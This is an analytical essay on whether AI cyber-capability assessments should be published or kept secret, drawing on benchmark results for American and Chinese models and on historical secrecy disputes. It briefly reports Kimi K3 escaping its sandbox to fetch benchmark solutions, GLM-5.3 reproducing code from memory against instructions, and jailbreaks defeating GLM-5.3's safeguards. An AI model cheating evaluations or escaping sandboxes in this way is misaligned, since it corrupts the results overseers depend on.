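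Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told AFP that both countries were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks. Published assessments could have contributed to that understanding, and an expert like him might pass it on to officials. He also said that China feared others would use "security" to restrict its technology. Someone with that fear could read an American report on a dangerous American model as an argument for export controls.

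These sources show that Chinese readers took the capability seriously and that some worked from the original documents. None shows that a ministry changed a plan because of a published result. Chinese behaviour is also no guide to how other governments use such results. Russia, for example, has no laboratory as close to the American leaders as Z.ai or Moonshot, so its officials may depend more on foreign publications.

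### How long a disclosed level stays informative

A government can learn a good deal about a withheld American model by testing an open-weight model of similar strength. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models arrive 4 to 7 months after closed models with comparable cyber skills. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

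AISI measured the gap by comparing the release dates of models that performed about equally well. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the longer corporate range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

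On the same range, DeepSeek's model did worse than the headline estimate implies, scoring below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models for cyber work. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

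AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon an open model would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made. The first tests afterwards suggested that it would take some time. According to NIST, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, reached step 17 of the cyber range The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did finish the range once in ten attempts, but it took full control in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

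GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap a few weeks later. Its weights were due at the end of August, less than five months after the Mythos Preview card. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's analysis of the model, and *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times) gathers test results from Anthropic, NIST and Irregular. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives Epoch AI's estimate of the lag.

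| Tester | What it compared | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, in The Straits Times | Overall cyber skill | About 4 months behind leading American systems |
| Epoch AI, in Barry | Its index of cyber skill | 6 to 7 months behind the closed models |
| Anthropic, in The Straits Times | Working attacks on software flaws | 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos |
| Irregular, in The Straits Times | Multi-stage attack scenarios | 3 of 13 completed at least once; GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test |

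The model is close to Mythos at writing exploits but well behind Astra at complete operations. A single figure for its lag in months hides this difference. Irregular had seen a similar pattern in Kimi K3, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to basic security knowledge than to reliability, meaning the ability to keep a long operation coherent and recover from setbacks.

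The Chinese models can also come out ahead in a test. In November the Israeli company A Security had seven models attack web applications it had built for the test, so that no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, the same as the best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A Security ran each model inside its own four-agent system and supplied the leads, which would hide some of the weaknesses Irregular saw.

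Cheating on tests may make open models look closer to American models than they are. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. Business Standard reported that in a test by the American company Frontier Security, Kimi K3 found a gap in its sandbox and looked up the benchmark's solutions on GitHub. American models also cheat, so it isn't clear how much this distorts the comparison.

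If the lag is 4 to 7 months, a rival can run a model roughly as strong as the assessed one within that time. The assessment then adds less to what the rival can learn by testing its own model. It is also a poor guide to the stronger models the rival would face by then, however well the rival understands the older one. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed models' time horizon would have grown by a factor of 1.8 after 4 months and 2.8 after 7.

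Rivals can still learn something from the assessment that they can't learn from the open model alone. A Russian or Iranian engineer can run GLM-5.3 to learn what it does to a copy of a ministry's network, but needs a published comparison to learn that an American company had a comparable model in April. Anthropic, AISI and NIST have published several. The engineer can then treat GLM-5.3 as a stand-in for Mythos and run the realistic tests that the public documents lack. A score that meant little in April therefore becomes more useful once rivals can download an equivalent model.

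This kind of testing doesn't require a special relationship with the developer. Japan's AI safety institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). An intelligence agency could run the same tests without publishing the results.

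### What China's laboratories reveal

Information also flows in the other direction, by some measures more freely. Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It said it had deliberately trained the model to do this by letting it practise in controlled environments, and it gave selected security partners early access, Axios reports.

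An August news report by Baptista and Chen describes the protections as screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's approach, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Some American supporters of openness would recognise that argument.

Moonshot went further in one respect when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, publishing a measurement of the effect of removing cyber-related data from the model's training. The released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, and a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Nobody has independently verified the figures. If they are accurate, a foreign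 analyst learns that Moonshot can build a stronger hacking model than the one it gives away, much as readers learned from Anthropic's card about a model they couldn't have.

Foreign governments learn more from the weights than from any of these statements, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and measure the model directly. American testers do this routinely. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and called it the most capable model from a Chinese developer at its release, though still behind leading American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) largely agrees with AISI that the model's cyber skills resemble those of Opus 4.6. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed two weeks later, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September.

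The last three appeared after officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing assessments. Officials may have made an exception for new foreign models, or may have wanted to hide only America's capability.

If that was the policy, it didn't fully work, because NIST and AISI had to print the American results to show how far Kimi K3 was behind. Those results included the 28.5 steps and the 6 and 7 successes in ten. They were measured with the American models' safeguards disabled, which a foreign customer couldn't do, so a Chinese analyst could learn something new about American models from the Kimi K3 report.

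Private testers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and campaigns for tighter limits on Chinese AI. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. But Irregular also reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks, so Anthropic's tests aren't the only evidence that the model's safeguards are weak.

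American companies publish long assessments of models that outsiders may not be able to run, while Chinese companies have published shorter claims about models that outsiders can inspect in detail. American intelligence therefore probably learns more about Chinese commercial models than Chinese intelligence learns about American ones, because it can test the models itself instead of relying on the developer's account.

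Neither kind of openness covers models that a state keeps to itself. ChinaTalk notes that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's computing power for AI, and one of its writers argues that a secret model would be easier to hide than the factories Mao had built in remote regions. In July she put the chance that Beijing would keep its first Mythos-level model to itself at 45%, higher than for less secret alternatives. Three colleagues put it between 10% and 20%. GLM-5.3 then became public after a two-week delay, which supports the colleagues' estimates if Anthropic is right that it is in the same class as Mythos. Either country could still have a separate military model.

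China may also become less open. Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. In October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to discover flaws. If officials applied such rules to general-purpose models, American testers would lose the easiest way to measure them and would have to rely on Chinese companies' own accounts.

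### Evidence that would settle the question

Those draft export controls have a known date, so they could in principle show that a published assessment had an effect. They came six months after the Mythos Preview card and about a month after CAISI's report on GLM-5.3. According to The Indian Express, the draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. That reasoning could have come from American test results, Chinese companies' own tests, the incidents of the summer or the WeChat worm, and the timing doesn't show which.

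If a Chinese procurement notice asked for a model that could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network within 100 million tokens, that would suggest the buyer had drawn on AISI's published work. Those numbers come from AISI's cyber range, and a buyer would be unlikely to arrive at them independently. A translated system card in a state institute's bulletin would be weaker evidence, since it would show that the institute had circulated the document but not that anyone had acted on it.

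Historians can often learn more about where a government got its information from copied errors than from accurate figures, which the government could have found through its own tests. The British government's April letter to business leaders, for example, rounded AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months to four. If a foreign defence plan used the rounded figure and credited Britain with it, the letter would be a likely source.

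Archives may eventually provide better evidence of what rivals learned from published assessments. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project and still printed a Russian translation of the report. Outsiders could compare what the spies and the report contributed only decades later, when Soviet records became available. To allow a similar comparison, Chinese or Russian files on Mythos Preview would have to include the analysts' other sources as well as their notes on the card, because the notes alone would not show what the analysts already knew.

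## Whether secrecy would hold, and what it would cost

Soviet spies stole a great deal of information about the American atomic bomb, but one Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, guessed that the project existed when he noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and the American journal *Physical Review* had published a short report of the discovery. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, he went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no responses and almost nothing else on fission, and the best-known physicists in the field had stopped publishing.

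Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that spring urging that Soviet scientists do the same. American physicists had in fact been withholding fission papers since 1940 under a voluntary arrangement with journal editors. In September 1942, the Soviet leadership ordered uranium research to resume. It put Igor Kurchatov in charge of a new laboratory early the next year and tested a bomb in August 1949.

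Flyorov's letter may have mattered less than the story suggests. Soviet intelligence already had material from Britain's secret study of whether a bomb was feasible, which was far more informative than missing journal papers. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a project probably existed, but not how far it had got.

The same policy of silence may have worked better against Germany. At Columbia University in 1940, Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it might suit a reactor. Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish the figure. In Heidelberg the next year, Walther Bothe measured a much higher figure, probably because his graphite was impure, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this set the project back, because the Germans also thought pure graphite was too expensive. A reactor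 builder could have used Fermi's figure to choose a material, but someone building a model gets no such help from a benchmark score.

### How to read a missing result

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper that explains when staying silent reveals a secret. In their basic case, a seller can prove how good a product is. Because sellers of the best products have every reason to offer proof, buyers assume that a seller who offers none has something to hide.

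A government that wants a rival to underestimate its models has the opposite incentive. Suppose such a government tests a model on a secret cyber range, and the success rate is equally likely to be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The government can publish the result or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one.

If the government never publishes, the rival's best guess is the average, 50%. But a government with a result of 10% or 30% would do better to publish, because the rival's estimate would fall. Once the rival expects that, it takes silence to mean a result of 50% or more, and its best guess rises to 70%, the average of the remaining results. Now a government with a result of 50% also gains by publishing, and so on.

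| Results the government publishes | Results it hides | Rival's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50% |
| 10, 30 | 50, 70, 90 | 70% |
| 10, 30, 50 | 70, 90 | 80% |
| 10, 30, 50, 70 | 90 | 90% |

In the end only the strongest result stays hidden, and the rival knows what it is.

Real governments rarely fit the example this neatly. For one thing, the rival may not know that a test took place. Suppose the chance of that is one half, and that the government publishes any result up to 50%. Silence then has two possible causes. Either there was no test (probability 0.5, with an average guess of 50%), or the result was 70% or 90% (probability 0.2, with an average of 80%). The rival's estimate is

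(0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 80) / 0.7 ≈ 59%

A government with a result of 70% is now better off keeping quiet, so the chain stops there and the secret partly survives.

Publishing can also have other drawbacks. If the test contained flaws that only the NSA knew about, officials might withhold even a weak result to keep those flaws secret, so a rival couldn't infer a strong result from their silence. The rival also has to know whether the publisher would want it to overestimate or underestimate the model's capabilities. If a developer dropped the cyber section from its next system card, customers might suspect an embarrassingly low score, while a foreign intelligence service might suspect an alarmingly high one.

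A blanket rule avoids the problem. If officials never publish a result, good or bad, the rival's estimate stays at 50%. But they have to keep to the rule even when they have a reassuring result they would love to announce, and they have to adopt it before their silence can reveal anything. Flyorov noticed a change from publishing to not publishing. When officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing its assessments, the press reported it, so a foreign analyst could learn of the change without searching a library.

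CAISI went on to publish assessments of three Chinese models. The halt was closer to a blanket rule for American models, so a rival government can infer little about an American model's score from the absence of a report. It could infer more if officials started publishing reports on American models that scored badly.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, warning that members who published or presented work on cryptography might be breaking arms-export rules. Academics had just invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and several were due to discuss it at a conference that October. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own. The conference went ahead, but on a university lawyer's advice Martin Hellman of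 Stanford presented his students' work for them. At MIT, the inventors of the RSA cipher held back copies of their paper for some months while lawyers considered the matter.

The government also tried to compel secrecy. In 1978 it put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months after protests. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the NSA settled on a voluntary system, in which authors could send the agency their papers before publication and were free to ignore its advice. Davida, who was a member, dissented.

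The agency delayed some of this work by months at most. RSA appeared in a journal in February 1978, and public-key methods later became a basis of internet security.

Britain kept the same idea secret for much longer. Mathematicians at GCHQ worked out the main elements of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, and the agency did not reveal this until 1997. But Britain's lead lasted only a few years, because the Americans had found the same thing independently by 1977. Secrecy gained more time for differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. IBM's researchers knew of it in 1974 and said nothing at the NSA's request, and outsiders didn't publish it until about 1990.

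These cases resemble AI testing in that much of the knowledge belongs to universities and companies outside government control. But a test score, unlike a cryptography paper, doesn't teach the reader a technique. And while anyone with enough talent could have invented RSA, even a talented researcher can't measure Mythos Preview without access to it. A secret score is therefore safer than a secret idea while the developer restricts the model, and much less safe once the model is on sale.

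A closer parallel to the 1970s dispute arose between AI companies and the NSA in December 2026, when the agencies revealed that AI developers had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography. This time the companies cooperated, and Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others backed the government's guidance in a joint statement. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been "briefed on something" and that it was a big deal, but said he couldn't yet give all the details.

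A foreign cryptographer could still collect some clues. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its models had found a new theoretical method for cracking mathematical problems used in encryption, though it did not allow practical attacks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's new guidance told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some in wide use. That list would be a sensible place to start looking for the weakness, though it doesn't prove where the weakness lies, because the agency also wanted to prepare for quantum computers. Officials had accepted this risk because they wanted people to upgrade, and it is hard to hurry people without telling them that something has happened.

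### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

Early in 1979 the American government learned that *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, was about to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had put the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act, whose "born secret" category covers such designs, and in March Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from printing the article.

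The order lasted about six months. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped the case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. Building a bomb takes much more than a description, and there is no good evidence that the article helped anyone do it.

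The government's lawsuit confirmed that Morland had got something important right, and it made people like Hansen more eager to pursue the subject. Asking a court to suppress an AI company's test result would have the same effects. Everyone would know that the result existed and that officials found it alarming, which might well be most of what a rival wanted to learn.

The comparison is otherwise loose. The government could at least argue that a reader might use the mechanism Morland's article described, but AISI's statement that Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps gives readers no mechanism to use. The law also differs, since there is no born-secret category for cyber capability.

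### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and the exact mutations.

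Officials hoped to give the full details to scientists and health authorities who needed them. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 doubted that anyone could set up such a system quickly and preferred to publish everything after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions with more explanation, and supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full in May, about four and a half months after the board's original recommendation, and *Science* published Fouchier's in full in June, about six months after it.

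The additional explanation reduced some of the alarm. Early press coverage had suggested the virus was both deadly and easy to catch, but the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air didn't die. Caveats in AI assessments can also reduce alarm, as when AISI explains that a range had no defenders. Redacting them along with the dangerous details would make the headline result seem more alarming than the full research supports.

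Of the three disputes, this one most resembles the debate about tiered disclosure, and it suggests that a restricted channel is hard to set up quickly. AI companies have an advantage because some channels for sharing already exist. The information at stake is much less similar, though. A skilled laboratory could have used the mutations as instructions, so their equivalent in AI would be a working exploit or a method for training models to hack. A score would be equivalent to just the fact that the virus spread between ferrets, which the board was always willing to publish.

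### Four conditions from 1982

The Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American science. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, usually called the Corson report. It found that a substantial amount of technology was leaking to the Soviet Union, but that open scientific communication accounted for only a small part of it compared with spying, legal sales and other routes.

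The panel wanted universities to be free to do and publish their research unless a technology met all four of these conditions:

- it was developing fast, with a short time between basic science and application
- it had direct military uses, or was a dual-use technology involving production techniques
- getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term
- the United States was the only source, or any friendly countries that could also supply it had equally secure controls

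If the Soviet Union is replaced with a present-day rival, the parameters of an unreleased American model could meet all four conditions. A benchmark score easily meets the first and perhaps the second. It is less likely to meet the third, because knowing a model's score is very different from having the model. It is even less likely to meet the fourth, because AISI tests American models in London and publishes its findings.

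Three years later Reagan turned much of this into policy with National Security Decision Directive 189. It says the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should use classification where national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories. This rule discourages vaguer forms of pressure, such as asking researchers to treat unclassified work as sensitive.

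The directive helps some AI evaluators more than others. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. ExploitBench fits that definition quite well because researchers at Carnegie Mellon helped build it. But the directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development, so it gives little protection to a company that tests its own product. CAISI's reports fit the directive awkwardly because they are a government agency's own work.

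### Criticism of the classified framework

Critics of the current American system mainly complain that outsiders can't check it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts one reason for secrecy, which is that a public benchmark might help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Even security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure may never learn the results. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually examine the records.

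Hickok runs research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for more public oversight of AI. Her comparison with crash tests is imperfect, because a published crash test doesn't help anyone attack a car. But she asks only for a summary, which an agency could write without describing any exploits. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* similarly says that some details may deserve classification, but that the order requires no public criteria, no outside red team and no way to challenge a designation.

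The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA both setting and applying the standard, but doesn't propose making the benchmark public. It wants the Department of Defense to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access, and the agencies would keep the final decision.

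Checks by the centres would expose few secrets and would probably catch ordinary errors, such as a grader that marks right answers wrong. They would do less to address the worry about concentrated power, because the centres work for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. The centres would be independent of the companies but not entirely of the agency they were checking.

The government does not seem to have replied publicly to this objection. The order requires the NSA director to consult other officials, but they are all in the government too. The closest thing to an outside check is a separate voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord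 on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors would examine the companies, not the NSA's benchmark.

Secrecy may also make the programme less effective. Semafor reports industry concern that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for review because they know so little about what it involves. A voluntary scheme with secret rules will tend to attract the large developers who commented on the draft. If a smaller company then builds an unusually capable hacking model, the government may learn about it late.

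The civilian testers have lost some credibility as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more money and attention. There is no evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the centre could defend itself against that suspicion much more easily if it published its tests.

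### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian tendencies in American government, asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau for documents about the framework. It sued all four under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September.

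After narrowing its request in September, Protect Democracy wanted the text of the framework, the terms on which AI companies take part in the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. It isn't trying to get test results, and its *Complaint* (2026) says it does not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The complaint also argues that secrecy can hinder safety work. Within about six weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI and independent evaluators had published detailed accounts of how it happened. Companies and researchers then began working on fixes, but they couldn't know whether the government's framework tested for the same failure, or whether their fixes duplicated or conflicted with its requirements. This harm is plausible, although the complaint gives no example of anyone whose work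 has suffered.

The government answered on 30 October and released nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter and the accompanying index, which Protect Democracy posted online:

| Record withheld | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 cyber information-sharing law; privileged government advice |
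| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged government advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI laboratories about trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the agencies can't release any part of the records separately.

This is hard to reconcile with officials' earlier statements. In August a White House official defended keeping the framework private even though it was unclassified, and the national security exemption covers only properly classified material. Perhaps the official was imprecise, or somebody classified part of the document later. A judge could ask to see the document and decide whether the exemption applies.

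The government has a better case for hiding the partners' names. It says it does so because they come from confidential customer lists. A foreign intelligence service would also find it useful to know which organisations had an unreleased hacking model, because some of them would be easier to break into than the developer.

Even the refusal contains some information. The index lists the framework's title, length and date, and shows that the messages about trusted partners ran from 25 June to 17 September. A careful foreign reader can tell from these dates that the government was clearing partners before it had finished the framework and continued after GPT-6 Astra's release.

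The Information reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. There seems to be no public record of a court ruling by early December, so it is still unsettled whether the exemptions hold.

### One country's silence

In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and asked him to hold back his results on fission. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, reporting in *Nature* that April how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, a figure that suggested a chain reaction was possible. Two days later, two German scientists wrote to their war ministry about nuclear explosives. Other physicists had been discussing the possibility too, so the French paper may not have been the only cause. But the episode shows that secrecy among a dozen laboratories fails if even one of them refuses to take part.

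If five organisations know a result and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping it quiet for a year, the chance that all five do so is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If each has a 95% chance, the combined chance is still only 77%. Real organisations influence each other, and pressure from Washington could push several towards silence at once, which would make it more likely that all five keep quiet.

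The American government can order its own testing centre to stop publishing, but the June halt removed only one source of information about Astra. OpenAI published the Astra card in September, AISI published its own results for the model that month and again in December, and Irregular also reported its scores. A foreign analyst could still learn a good deal about Astra from these sources.

To keep assessments secret, Washington would have to influence British ministers, private testers and American companies at the same time. It has some leverage, because nobody can test a model without the developer's permission before its release, or while the developer restricts access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Under pressure from officials, a developer could refuse permission or grant it only if the tester agrees not to disclose the results. This could keep assessments of a withheld model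 secret for some months. Once the model goes on sale, customers could test it too, and the government would also have to persuade them to keep quiet without knowing who they all are.

Chinese developers are beyond this kind of pressure, and analysts can still use their open-weight models as stand-ins for hidden American ones.

Allies may also react badly to being left out. Axios lists them among those unsure how the framework works. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, and expects some to look for models from other countries. Allies could also do more testing themselves, as Japan has with GLM-5.3, and publish the results to reassure their own public. American secrecy would then lead to more published assessments, and the American government would have less control over them.

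Secrecy works best for results that few people know and nobody else can reproduce. An NSA test of a restricted model against secret flaws fits that description, as IBM's knowledge of differential cryptanalysis did, but a commercial model's score on a public benchmark doesn't.

### What would show that secrecy was worth it

A supporter of secrecy would need to show that a rival's plans were worse because it didn't know a result. If an American agency secretly showed that American models could get through a hardened network, and a Chinese ministry later budgeted on the assumption that they could not, the budget document would be good evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the ministry had postponed a defensive project for that reason. If another document showed that the ministry had got the same result from its own tests a month later, the advantage from secrecy would have lasted one month.

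GCHQ kept its secret for more than twenty years, but outsiders caught up after a few. This suggests that how long a secret is kept is a poor measure of how much secrecy helped. Judging the benefit would also require knowing what the agency did while it was ahead.

The drawbacks of secrecy would be easier to measure if officials kept records. Cleared assessors could count the errors they found in classified tests and how long each had gone unnoticed. The government could count the developers that declined a review and ask them why. It could also compare how quickly trusted partners and similar organisations outside the programme fixed the same flaws, although the partners would probably be better at security to begin with.

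Old results could provide a further check. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held for two years, the best models' time horizon would grow by a factor of about 34, and a two-year-old score would be of very little use for judging current models. The NSA could publish a hash of its scores now and release the scores after two years, leaving out the secret flaws and details of the targets. Researchers could then compare the scores with what foreign analysts had written in the meantime. If those analysts had estimated them about right from system cards and open-weight models, secrecy had achieved very little. If they had been badly wrong, it might have achieved something, and researchers would then need to find out whether the analysts' governments had acted on the mistake.
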